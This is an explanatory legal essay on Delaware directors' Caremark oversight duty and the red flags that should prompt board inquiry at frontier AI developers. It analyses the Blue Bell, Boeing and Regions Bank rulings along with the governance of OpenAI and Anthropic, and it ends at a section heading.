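# Red flags that should trigger a board inquiry into AI safety

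## What the law means by a red flag

In Delaware corporate law, a red flag is a warning sign that directors know about and that makes the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies bad faith. Directors who ignore one can be personally liable to the company for damages. Judges developed the rule in cases about kickbacks to doctors, money laundering and contaminated ice cream. It also applies to the directors of most frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Since 2023, safety staff at some of these companies have resigned or written public letters, and other warnings have come from regulators, whistleblowers and internal incident reports. Some of these signals should make a board investigate, but far fewer would make a director liable.

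### Boards, stockholders and derivative suits

Stockholders own a corporation but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, often about ten people who meet a few times a year. The board hires the chief executive, approves the biggest decisions and oversees the managers who do the rest. Most directors have other jobs. Most of what they know about the company comes from its managers, and they have to find out the rest themselves.

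A board is governed by the law of the state where the company is incorporated, wherever the company has its offices. Two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated in Delaware, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026). Directors of Delaware companies owe the company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves and deliberate before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to serve the company rather than themselves and to act in good faith. Directors act in bad faith when they knowingly disregard a duty, not when they are careless or use poor judgment.

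If directors breach one of these duties and the company loses money as a result, the claim belongs to the company, but the directors themselves would normally decide whether to sue. A derivative suit lets a stockholder sue on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or officers, with any damages going to the company. Because courts are reluctant to take the decision away from the board, the stockholder must either ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile, for instance because most of the directors face a substantial likelihood of personal liability. Amendments to Delaware's corporation statute in 2025 made futility harder to show at public companies by strengthening the presumption that their directors are disinterested, as the National Law Review's *Delaware Sees First Court Challenge Under Enhanced Director Safeguards* (2026) explains.

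Courts dismiss most oversight suits at the pleading stage, based on the complaint alone, before any director testifies. To write a complaint that survives, stockholders usually start by demanding the company's internal records, which is why board minutes are so important in these cases. Legislators have also restricted the right to demand those records.

### From Caremark to Blue Bell

In 1996 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the trial court for the state's corporate disputes, reviewed the settlement of a lawsuit against the directors of Caremark International, a health-care company. Caremark had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Chancellor William Allen approved the settlement as fair and wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings them information about compliance. He added that only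 a sustained or systematic failure would make them liable, and that such a claim was possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's standard. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The court recognised two ways a board can breach what lawyers now call the Caremark duty. It can make no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system (a reporting-system claim), or it can have a system, learn of warning signs and consciously ignore them (a red-flags claim). The court also placed the duty under loyalty rather than care, which greatly affects who pays damages. The stockholders lost because AmSouth had a reporting programme and its directors had seen no red flags.

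For over a decade, few plaintiffs did better. Charles Elson, a retired law professor who sits on Blue Bell's board, told Bloomberg Law that before Marchand, the bar was so high that nobody expected a board to be caught.

In 2015, listeria in ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries killed three people, and the company recalled all its products. Its board had no food safety committee, its minutes gave no detail of any discussion of the subject, and the directors were unaware of the red flags that preceded the outbreak, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. A stockholder, Jack Marchand, sued. The Court of Chancery dismissed his case, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Chief Justice Leo Strine wrote that the complaint supported an inference that the board "failed to implement any system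 to monitor Blue Bell's food safety performance or compliance", as quoted in The Texas Lawbook. The court reasoned that food safety is mission critical for a company that sells only ice cream. A mission-critical risk is one so central to the business that the board itself must monitor it.

The Caremark duty covers more than a company's central risks, though courts look harder at those. Some lawyers read *Marchand* as confining the duty to central risks, but Vice Chancellor Travis Laster rejected that reading in a 2023 ruling on McDonald's, according to the law firm Mayer Brown.

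According to the complaint in *Marchand*, no warnings reached Blue Bell's directors, so the case concerned the board's lack of a reporting system rather than a failure to act on red flags. A board can be liable for having no system to bring it bad news, but if it has one and a warning still doesn't arrive, it is usually safe from both claims. Warnings could easily fail to reach the board of an AI developer, because a safety researcher's memo may get as far as the chief executive and stop there.

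### The elements of a red-flags claim

In a hypothetical case, the head of a testing team at an AI developer tells two directors by email that managers released a new model before her team had finished testing it for dangerous capabilities. Months later, someone uses the model to do great damage, and a stockholder sues.

The stockholder first needs a strong warning sign. In its August 2026 ruling on Boeing, the Court of Chancery required signs that call for action so plainly that a director who ignores them can be taken to be knowingly neglecting a duty, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026). In *Algorithmic Oversight*, the law professor Pierluigi Matera counts repeated regulatory inquiries, operational anomalies and evidence that controls do not work. He also includes signs that the monitoring system is broken, such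 as an alert rate that stays flat for no evident reason, or outside complaints about a problem that internal tools never pick up. This last kind matters in practice for the many AI developers that use AI to monitor their AI. The tester's email would probably count as a sign if it was specific, but probably not if it said only that the company was moving too fast.

The next element is knowledge, which must be the directors' own. If the tester had written only to the chief executive, a director who never heard of her email could not have consciously ignored it. Matera makes the same point about automated monitoring in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that a board cannot disregard a warning that never appears, and that holding directors liable for missing it would turn the Caremark duty into a rule against negligence. This requirement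 makes paper trails valuable to plaintiffs, particularly a letter addressed to the board, which settles whether the directors were warned in a way that even many internal messages do not.

A red flag must also point to illegality or to a danger central to the business. In the McDonald's litigation, where stockholders alleged that directors had tolerated sexual harassment, Vice Chancellor Laster put the principle broadly, writing that fiduciaries are disloyal if they "consciously ignore evidence indicating that the corporation is suffering or will suffer harm". Other Delaware judges have been much less willing to apply that principle where nobody has broken a law. The harm also has to match the warning, so an email about unfinished tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons would do little to support a complaint about a leak of customer data.

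Last, the directors must have knowingly done nothing, and most claims fail on this point. If the two directors took the email to the full board, and the board questioned the managers and accepted an answer that later proved wrong, they made a mistake in good faith. The stockholders of McDonald's lost their case against the directors because the board had tried to repair the company's culture. Even a weak response may be enough to defeat a claim. Plaintiffs therefore look for minutes that record a warning at one meeting and no mention of it at the next five.

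### Why carelessness is not enough

Negligence, even gross negligence, does not breach the Caremark duty. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) writes that Delaware law demands "neither omniscience nor infallibility from directors", only a good-faith effort. Suing a careless board for breach of the duty of care would recover nothing at most companies. Since 1986 Delaware has let a company put a clause in its charter that frees directors from paying damages for breaches of care, and nearly all large companies have one. The clause cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith or knowing violations of law. Once *Stone* had placed oversight under the duty of loyalty, plaintiffs could recover damages from directors personally for oversight failures, but only if they proved bad faith.

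Two 2026 rulings, neither about oversight, show how the clause and its logic can lead courts to dismiss claims against directors, even when the board may have performed badly. In June, in a dispute over a biotechnology company's abandoned stock-market listing, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick dismissed the claims over the listing partly because the plaintiff had not alleged facts suggesting that each director acted in bad faith, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Breach Of Fiduciary Duty Claims* (2026). In August, Vice Chancellor Lori Will found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that the board of Whole Earth Brands, a sweetener maker, was grossly negligent in selling the company, and so denied the deal a statutory protection. Yet she dismissed all but two of the defendants because the plaintiffs had not pleaded a disloyalty claim against each one, according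 to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Declines To Apply Section 144 Safe Harbors* (2026).

### Lawbreaking and business risk

Delaware courts treat a warning that the company is breaking the law differently from a warning that it is taking a dangerous gamble. This is because stockholders invest so that managers will take risks, and a judge looking back at a disaster will find it hard not to think the risk was foolish. But nobody gives directors authority to make money illegally. The judge in the Boeing case made the same distinction in 2026, saying that directors have discretion over how to manage business risks but not over whether to obey clear legal obligations.

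The leading case on business risk is *Citigroup*, from 2009. After the bank lost billions, stockholders argued that its directors had ignored plain signs that the subprime mortgage market was collapsing. Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claims. The alleged red flags were mostly public signs of a worsening market, and the directors had failed to see the extent of a business risk, not fraud or crime within the bank.

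SolarWinds raised a harder question because the risk involved cybersecurity. Hackers hid malicious code in an update of the company's software, and thousands of customers installed it. In 2022 the Court of Chancery accepted that cybersecurity is mission critical for online service providers but dismissed the stockholders' suit. The hackers had committed the crime, and the stockholders had not alleged that the company broke any law. The board had also assigned cybersecurity to committees, even if those committees did little. The court left open the possibility of liability in an "extreme hypothetical".

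Uncertainty about whether a binding rule applies helps directors. Illumina, a biotechnology company, closed an acquisition despite a European Commission order not to. The Commission fined it about €432 million, and stockholders sued the directors for knowingly breaking the law. Before the suit was decided, Europe's highest court held that the Commission lacked jurisdiction. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Massey Claims Arising From Close Of Merger* (2026) reports that Vice Chancellor Paul Fioravanti dismissed the suit on October 30, 2026. He held that no valid European law had applied and that, in any case, the board had taken extensive legal advice and made a business judgment about an uncertain legal risk.

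These rulings matter for AI developers because so much safety practice is voluntary. The main instrument is the safety framework, in which a developer publishes its own rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it then requires. Where a statute such as California's SB 53 gives these rules legal force, a report that managers have skipped a required test may be a report of lawbreaking. Elsewhere, such a report is closer to the situation in *SolarWinds*, a warning about a grave risk that no law required the company to handle in a particular way.

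AI safety could still count, because *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, reads the cases as leaving room for a mission-critical risk that does not come from any statute. It looks for a company that relies heavily on the thing at risk, a widespread danger, and non-binding industry rules that indicate a duty to act. The paper finds it plausible that an AI application could be the extreme hypothetical of *SolarWinds*. A developer whose only product is a powerful model seems to fit this description well, perhaps better than SolarWinds did. But the argument rests on a case that the stockholders lost, and Blue Bell, the classic example of mission-critical risk, was bound by food-safety laws. The argument is too uncertain for a prudent plaintiff to rely on it or for a prudent director to assume it will fail.

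### How rarely these claims reach trial

Between 1996 and 2025, courts decided many motions to dismiss in Caremark cases but hardly ever held a full trial. On July 16, 2025, stockholders seeking $8 billion went to trial against Meta's directors and officers. An article listed on the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page calls it perhaps the first trial of a Caremark claim involving a public company's director. The stockholders alleged that Mark Zuckerberg and other leaders had ignored red flags about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. The case settled on its second day, as Bloomberg Law's *This Week in Chancery Court* notes, for $190 million. A similar case over suspicious opioid shipments, against directors of the drug distributor Cencora, settled for $111 million without a trial.

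*Marchand* therefore became the first oversight claim to go through a full trial. The trial opened on February 24, 2026, almost seven years after the Supreme Court had revived the claim. A committee of Blue Bell's board had investigated the outbreak and decided that the company should pursue the claims itself, but in 2024 it handed them back to the estate of Marchand, who had died. A lack of insurance may also have helped bring the case to trial, since insurers usually pay to settle such suits. Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) points to how little cover Blue Bell had.

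The testimony was worse for Blue Bell than the complaint had been. The company's vice president of operations testified that it found possible listeria in its products in 2011, but that the chief executive at the time stopped further testing and the company sold the ice cream (Bloomberg Law, *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing*, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Executive Grilled on US Army's Sanitation Concerns* (2026) reports that Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook pressed the company's leaders on complaints about plant sanitation from the US Army, a large customer. He wanted to know what they had known about the danger, when they had known it and what they had done, which are the elements of a red-flags claim in everyday words.

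The trial ended in late March. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors highly probable, though their evidence about how they monitored warnings, or failed to, had raised eyebrows in court. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Weekly Court of Chancery Calendar of Courtroom Proceedings* (2026) lists oral argument for the week of July 27, and Cook does not appear to have ruled since. Until he does, nobody can say with confidence what evidence proves bad faith at trial, because nearly all the existing law concerns what a complaint must allege.

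### The legal forms of AI developers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, are all Delaware companies. xAI is the exception among the best-known American developers. Its founders incorporated it in Nevada, and it is now part of SpaceX, a Texas company. Texas statutes presume that directors act in good faith, and a plaintiff must show fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law.

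Alphabet and Meta are ordinary corporations with publicly traded stock. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group, are public benefit corporations. A public benefit corporation seeks profit but also names a public benefit in its charter, and its directors must balance that benefit, the stockholders' financial interests, and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. This duty gives the public no right to sue. In Delaware, only stockholders who together own at least 2 percent of the shares can sue over the balancing. At a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2 percent. The directors also have the same Caremark duty as any others, and as the statute is written, stockholders with smaller holdings can still sue over it. Other questions about such boards remain open. In July 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. v. Tilden Park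 Capital Management L.P.* (2026), a Delaware Court of Chancery judge had to consider for the first time whether and how the duty to seek the best price in a sale applies to them.

In a private company, the only possible plaintiffs are founders, employees who own shares, and investors, who may prefer to raise concerns privately rather than sue. A public listing adds many more. According to a Financial Times headline of November 18, 2026, carried on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Anthropic was pricing an initial public offering at $83 a share. If the sale went through, anyone who bought a share could sue over later failures of oversight.

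A nonprofit has no stockholders. If it is a charity, the state's attorney general usually holds its directors to account. This matters for OpenAI because a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group and appoints the Group's directors. The Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the safety of OpenAI's models, belongs to the Foundation's board. Under conditions that Delaware's attorney general set when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee can review safety practices, require changes to them, and halt the release of a model. An investor in OpenAI Group could bring a derivative suit against the Group's directors. It would be much harder for the investor to hold the committee's members liable for what they did as Foundation directors, although most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the Group's board after the restructuring.

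The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. Under terms Anthropic published in 2023, they hold a special class of stock that lets them elect some of the directors and, in time, a majority. They have no published power to stop a release. If they thought the board was ignoring a danger, their main remedy would be to change its members, which is slow, and the directors would still have a duty to respond to the danger in the meantime.

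### Two thresholds

The threshold for liability is very high, but the threshold for a sensible board inquiry is much lower, and no court sets it. A board inquiry here means fact-finding that directors order and control, rather than a review run by management. Whether one is sensible depends on how bad the problem would be, how much more likely the red flag makes it, and how much time and money the inquiry would take.

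Delaware law gives directors ample room to act below the first threshold. In April 2026 the Court of Chancery upheld the decision of the board of Market Basket, a supermarket chain, to suspend and then dismiss a very successful chief executive. He had resisted the board's oversight and its requests for information, and directors had heard that managers close to him were planning a walkout like one that had badly hurt the company in 2014. Mondaq's *Board Authority Prevails Over Performance In CEO Removal* (2026) reports the court's holding that boards may act on credible risks before harm occurs. The ruling permits such action but does not require it. But if credible concern can justify removing a chief executive, it can surely justify asking questions. The invented tester's email about unfinished tests might never support a verdict against anyone, but it would be reason enough for the two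 directors to ask for the test records that week.

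## Boeing: two rulings on the same duty

Delaware Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn has twice decided whether stockholders could sue Boeing's directors for neglecting aircraft safety. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) let most of a suit over two fatal crashes go ahead. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) dismissed a suit over a panel that blew off a jet in flight. She applied much the same law both times, but the first board had received almost no regular information about safety. The second had received so much that the stockholders took ninety-five pages to describe it.

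### The board after Lion Air

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The MAX was a new version of Boeing's best-selling jet. Its flight-control software included MCAS, which could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor and which Boeing had not described in the pilots' manual. On March 10, 2019, the same software brought down an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, killing another 157 people.

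The red-flags claim concerned the months between the crashes. Zurn was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to accept the stockholders' factual allegations, many of them taken from Boeing's board records. By mid-November 2018 the directors knew that a nearly new plane had crashed and that the press was questioning what Boeing had told pilots about MCAS. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, repeatedly assured them that the plane was safe and blamed errors by pilots and maintenance crews. According to the stockholders, the directors never pressed him for more. The board held its first call about the crash on November 23, more than three weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional. In February 2019, a month before the second crash, the directors considered an investigation of their own but postponed it while regulators did their work.

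Zurn found it reasonable to infer that the board had treated the Lion Air crash as an anomaly, a public relations problem and a litigation risk. The directors had discussed the crash, but they had not tried to find out whether the plane was safe to fly. For a board deciding whether to open an inquiry, the most useful part of the ruling is that discussing the crash did not protect the directors when they discussed only its effect on the company.

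### What the first board lacked

The reporting-system claim concerned the years before the Lion Air crash. No committee of Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee dealt mostly with financial risk. The board did not regularly set aside meeting time for safety, and no rule required managers to report on it. Managers sent information when they chose to, and most of it was favourable or concerned strategy. Some of them had seen warning signs about the 737 MAX, but these never reached the directors.

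The Boeing case closely resembled the Blue Bell case. Aircraft safety is roughly as central to Boeing as food safety is to an ice-cream maker, and federal regulation did not excuse the board from monitoring it. The D&O Diary (2021), a blog about directors' and officers' liability, divides the ruling into two periods: before the Lion Air crash, when the board lacked an oversight system, and between the two crashes, when it ignored red flags.

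The stockholders also needed facts that suggested bad faith. For the reporting-system claim, they had an unusual source in the directors' own public statements. After the crashes, David Calhoun, a director who later became chief executive, gave interviews describing a board that had reacted quickly and weighed grounding the fleet, but the board records suggested otherwise. Because the directors had claimed to take these steps, Zurn inferred that they had known a responsible board would take them.

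The judge allowed only some of the claims to proceed. Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* notes that she dismissed those against Boeing's officers. She also rejected the claim that the board had bought Muilenburg's silence with a generous exit package. In *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, Boeing's director defendants replied that she had ruled on a partial record and that they expected the full record, including complete transcripts of Calhoun's remarks, to support their position.

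In November 2021, before anyone had tested the allegations, the parties settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing, and a set of governance reforms. No court has found that Boeing's directors acted in bad faith, and the 2021 opinion's account of their conduct remains a set of well-documented allegations.

### The rebuilt oversight system

By the time of the next accident, Boeing's board had an aerospace safety committee. Its members were independent directors with backgrounds in engineering, manufacturing, aviation or safety, and they met at least twenty-three times between January 2022 and July 2024. Boeing had also set up a safety organisation that reported to this committee and to the chief engineer. The company had separated the roles of chief executive and board chair and promised that at least three directors would have relevant expertise.

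According to Zurn, the full board met at least every two months and discussed aircraft safety each time. Managers presented the safety and quality risks of the commercial aircraft business at every meeting, and the chief aerospace safety officer gave a separate update twice a year. The safety committee received a register of risks, reports on recent incidents with an assessment of their causes, and updates on Speak Up, a confidential channel for employees to raise concerns. The incident reports were meant to inform the directors of serious events within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable. The audit committee received an annual report on compliance risks.

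Boeing had also signed a deferred prosecution agreement with the Department of Justice in January 2021. Prosecutors would hold back a criminal charge over the Federal Aviation Administration's evaluation of the 737 MAX as long as Boeing kept to the terms. Boeing agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $243.6 million and more than $2 billion in compensation, and to improve its compliance programme, including its controls on manufacturing records. In May 2021 it settled three FAA cases about its oversight of suppliers for about $27 million, of which the FAA would forgive $10 million if Boeing made certain corrections.

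### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX lost a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, at 15,000 feet while climbing out of Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries, and the plane landed safely.

Spirit AeroSystems, which built about 70 percent of each 737 MAX, had delivered the fuselage with defective rivets. To replace them, Boeing's workers had to open the door plug, which meant taking out four bolts. Nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs. The workers replaced the rivets and closed the plug without putting the bolts back. They did not record the removal or carry out a quality inspection afterwards, and Boeing delivered the plane.

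The FAA then audited Boeing and Spirit and found 97 alleged instances of noncompliance. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, traced the blowout to production mishaps that it considered systemic. The Department of Justice concluded that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement, and in 2025 Boeing agreed to pay a further $444.5 million to the families of those killed in the two crashes.

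The new suit followed an earlier disaster, promises to do better, and another failure in the same factories. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) described the argument that such a history should make directors easier to hold liable. Zurn did not adopt that argument, and counted the reforms in the directors' favour as evidence that they had been trying.

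### Why "dozens" of red flags failed

The stockholders said the board had seen and ignored "dozens" of red flags. They drew nearly all of these from about three years of routine reports to the board and its committees, which they had obtained by demanding company records. To get past the motion to dismiss, they had to show that most of the twelve directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability. Zurn accepted none of the warnings as a red flag, and her reasons differed between groups of warnings.

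Many of the reports concerned ordinary business risk. The directors knew that Boeing had an inexperienced workforce after the pandemic, that some parts from Spirit arrived with defects, and that workers were redoing jobs and doing others out of sequence as planes moved down the line. These conditions make mistakes more likely, but none of them was illegal in itself, and Zurn thought they showed only the general hazards of building complicated machines.

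Another warning was closely related to the cause of the accident but lacked detail. The FAA requires manufacturers to record the removal of parts, and the missing record for the door plug is one reason nobody noticed the missing bolts. The compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 disclosed that the FAA had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of formal action. The stockholders argued that some of these concerned removal records, but the claim failed because they could not show that the directors knew this.

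That result is hard to fault as a reading of bad faith, but it should worry board members. The directors knew that their regulator was taking formal action, but no one alleged that they knew its exact subject. A careful director would have asked, yet under this part of the ruling, a director who doesn't ask may be better protected than one who asks and learns that mechanics are removing parts from planes without recording it.

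The reports on stamping were much more specific. Boeing's workers stamp a record to certify that they have completed a required manufacturing step, and some were stamping incorrectly. Managers told the board that the rate of noncompliance had stayed steady from 2021 through 2023 and that their efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn still saw no red flag, because managers had looked for root causes, introduced mandatory training, simplified instructions and written corrective plans, and in her view the reports did not show that the board itself needed to act.

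This is the most debatable part of the decision. The reports described breaches of manufacturing requirements, in the area where Boeing had most reason to be careful, and showed two years of effort without much result. Zurn read them as evidence that the board was watching managers work through a stubborn problem, but they can also be read as notice to the board that the remedy wasn't working. Her reading follows from the bad-faith standard, since directors who believe that managers are fixing a problem are not consciously ignoring it, even if they believe it for too long.

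### The "sufficiently similar" test

The remaining reports did not count as red flags because they covered other problems, namely debris left inside aircraft, unapproved parts, poor control of tools, and pressure on the Boeing employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf. The stockholders did not allege that any of these had contributed to the blowout.

A red flag must be "sufficiently similar" to the harm that follows. Zurn took the phrase from older Delaware cases, including a 2016 ruling on the chipmaker Qualcomm and a 2022 ruling about gas explosions in Massachusetts. The misconduct that the warning implies must resemble the misconduct that caused the harm closely enough that the board's decision to do nothing was a cause of that harm. A derivative suit seeks to recover the company's losses. If the directors ignored a warning about tools but the loss came from missing bolts,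 their inaction on tools didn't cause that loss.

The test is easy to apply to the 2021 facts because the warning was an earlier crash very similar to the later one. Two planes of the same model crashed within five months after the same software forced their noses down.

Whether the earlier warnings counted for the 2024 accident depended on how one described its cause. If the cause was careless manufacturing, then loose tools, debris and false stamps were all symptoms of it, and the safety board's finding of systemic problems gives this description some support. If the cause was a failure to record and inspect the reopening of a door plug, hardly anything in the ninety-five pages matched. Zurn used the narrower description. She did not say how narrow a description may be, and a later court could reasonably count a warning about one kind of unrecorded work toward an accident caused by another.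 But a stockholder will need to show more than that the warning and the accident both concerned safety.

The test is a poor guide for directors who want to prevent accidents, because it works backwards from a known harm. When a report arrives, nobody knows which harm is coming. Debris in finished aircraft deserved the board's attention whether or not it ever caused a crash.

### The production schedule

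The stockholders also argued that the board had approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or legally. They modelled this argument on a 2011 ruling about Massey Energy, a coal company. The complaint in that case alleged that Massey's chief executive knowingly flouted mine-safety laws to cut costs.

Zurn thought the comparison weak because the stockholders did not claim that the targets themselves broke any law. The stockholders' own allegations also suggested that the schedule was flexible. In a December 2022 presentation, managers marked staffing, quality, supply and the state of the factories as risks to the planned rate for the 737 MAX and moved the deadlines back by months. Boeing had paused 737 production three times that year.

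The opinion attributes the December 2022 decision to management and refers to delays in raising the production rate when defects or regulators' orders required them. Zurn treated these as support for the presumption that the board had set its targets in good faith and delayed them when necessary. A summary by the law firm Skadden describes a board that had agreed to slow production for quality and safety, which overstates the ruling's evidence that the directors themselves chose safety over output. The ruling does suggest that a record of missed or postponed targets can help a board in court, even though managers usually find such a record embarrassing.

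### Does more reporting raise the risk of liability?

A director could conclude from the second suit that it is safer to know less. Stockholders may later obtain any report to the board, and each one helps establish what the directors knew. Boeing's reforms produced hundreds of pages of such material, and the stockholders built their case from it.

Zurn answered that the stockholders' theory risked turning thorough reports to the board "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". The Caremark duty is meant to push boards to monitor more closely, and it would make no sense to hold directors liable for doing what it requires. She also quoted Boeing's lawyers, who wrote that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". A report about a general risk may show only that the reporting system works.

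The outcomes of the two suits support her. Only the second board, which received many reports, got its case dismissed. The first board received few, and its ignorance did not help because the lack of information was the basis of the reporting-system claim. The second board's records also helped its defence, since Zurn could read the full documents that the stockholders quoted and see what managers were doing about each problem. Nelles, Traps and colleagues emphasise this in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, though their firm represents Boeing and the directors.

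The objection still has some force. A board that receives a thousand reports is more likely to have received one that plainly described the coming disaster, and receiving the other 999 won't protect directors who ignored it. Directors who never noticed it were careless rather than disloyal, but a judge reading the complaint may infer that they understood it. The sensible response is to have someone sort the reports and put the serious ones first, because stopping the reports would recreate the problem in the 2021 ruling.

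### Can a board protect itself by receiving reports?

The opposite worry seems more serious to me. If regular reporting defeats a reporting-system claim, and a management plan for each problem defeats a red-flags claim, directors could protect themselves by collecting reports and plans. The stamping reports show how this might work. Each year the board would learn that a problem persisted and that managers had a plan, and that would be enough to protect the directors.

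Lawyers who advise boards recognize the value of documentation. Wachtell Lipton calls a properly documented oversight effort a bulwark against liability. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) reads the decision as a practical roadmap, which includes keeping a contemporaneous record that the board engaged with the risks reported to it. A board that follows this advice honestly will probably oversee safety better. But a judge at the pleading stage has little way to tell an honest record from one that is merely well drafted, because no witness has testified about whether the training worked or whether any director read the slides.

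Directors act in bad faith if they know the company is breaking the law and choose to let it continue, and the reports become evidence against them. Directors who win an oversight suit can still face other claims. A federal judge in Virginia had refused to dismiss claims that Boeing's directors were responsible for misleading statements about safety, and Zurn held only that this did not prove bad-faith oversight. Boeing itself kept paying for its failures, whatever happened to its directors.

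Commentators disagree about how far Delaware law has moved. Shapira's *Max Oversight Duties* (2022) took the first Boeing decision as a sign of a new era of heightened duties. Yim, Cohen and colleagues, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, see a return to the older view that oversight claims almost never survive. Skadden considers the second decision especially significant while other states are trying to persuade companies to leave Delaware by calling its law too hard on directors.

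The facts explain more of the difference than a change in the law does. Yim and colleagues themselves cite the years of reform, the lack of any deliberate decision to break the law, and the minor injuries. The injuries should carry little weight, because what directors knew before an accident doesn't depend on how many people it hurts, and a plane that loses part of its side at 15,000 feet could easily have killed someone. Zurn, by then a Delaware Supreme Court justice sitting as a trial judge for this case, did not rest her analysis on the small number of injuries.

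### The test for a board with many reports

Under the 2021 ruling, directors must receive safety information regularly, not at managers' discretion. If an event casts real doubt on the product's safety, they must also make a genuine effort to find out whether it is safe. Boeing's board had to do this after the Lion Air crash but, on the facts alleged, accepted the chief executive's word.

The 2026 ruling sets the test for a board that already has the reports. At least one report must have clearly shown that the company was breaking the law or heading for a particular serious harm, the directors must have understood this and consciously done nothing, and that same kind of harm must have followed. Repeated reports about known problems that managers are visibly working on will not normally meet this test. To prevent an accident, and not only win a lawsuit, a board should still ask what the regulator's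 letters are about and why the corrective plan has produced no improvement for two years.

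## Regions Bank and Teligent: warnings from regulators and staff

In September 2025, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick decided two oversight cases less than four weeks apart. For Teligent, a maker of generic drugs, she dismissed the red-flags claim and let the reporting-system claim proceed. For Regions Bank, she did the reverse. Regulators and employees had been warning both companies for years, and an AI developer's board is likely to get its warnings from the same two sources. As in the Boeing cases, these were rulings on motions to dismiss. McCormick decided only whether liability was reasonably conceivable on the facts the plaintiffs alleged, and did not find that any director had done wrong.

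### Overdraft fees at Regions

From August 2018 to July 2021, Regions charged overdraft fees on some debit card purchases that it had approved after checking that the customer had enough money. The bank often settled debit card payments one to three days after approving them, and if other payments had emptied the account by then, the customer owed a fee.

The *Consent Order* (2022) from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gives an example of Regions Bank's overdraft fees. A customer with $100 makes five $10 purchases. The next day a $120 cheque clears and takes the account below zero. When the five purchases settle on the third day, the bank charges a $36 fee on each, for a total of $180 on $50 of spending it had already approved. The CFPB found the practice unfair and abusive. Regions agreed to refund about $141 million and pay a $50 million penalty, without admitting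 or denying the findings. Katherine Brewer, a stockholder, then sued to recover the $191 million from the bank's directors and officers.

Regions had risk and audit committees responsible for monitoring compliance with federal rules, and their minutes recorded several discussions of overdraft fees. McCormick (2025), in *Brewer v. Turner*, saw "no straight-faced argument" that the bank lacked a reporting system, so the remaining question was what the directors had learned from it.

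### The alleged red flags

| Alleged red flag | When it reached the board | What the directors did | McCormick's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other banks' overdraft settlements, a 2016 regulators' webinar, a 2019 regulator's publication | No facts showing that it did | Nothing alleged | Not red flags, but they strengthened inferences from what the board did see |
| Senators' letters of July 2017 and April 2020 | Unclear | Did not discuss the 2020 letter | No cause for alarm |
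| CFPB order against another bank, USAA, January 2019 | February 2019 | Compared the two banks' practices and widened the remit of a staff working group | Concerned different violations |
| Federal Reserve bulletin on unfair overdraft fees, July 2018 | February 2019, then October and December | Resolved in October 2019 to change the order in which the bank settled payments | Described the same practice, but hard to call a red flag by itself |
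| Draft complaint by the former deputy general counsel, November 2019 | November 2019 | Hired a law firm; the fees continued until July 2021 | The most powerful red flag |

The senators' letters show that attention from a public figure may be a weak warning sign. The first was a request for information, sent a year before the period at issue began. The second was a request that fifteen banks stop charging overdraft fees during the pandemic, with no accusation that any of them had broken the law.

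The Federal Reserve's bulletin came much closer to being a red flag, because it described the practice at Regions. In October 2019 the bank's chief risk officer told two board committees that a change in the settlement order would address possible noncompliance. The directors' lawyers called the bulletin the first of its kind, but McCormick replied that regulators had been giving the same guidance since at least 2016. Even so, she hesitated to treat the bulletin as a red flag until a company lawyer had told the board that Regions was breaking the law.

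### The lawyer's complaint

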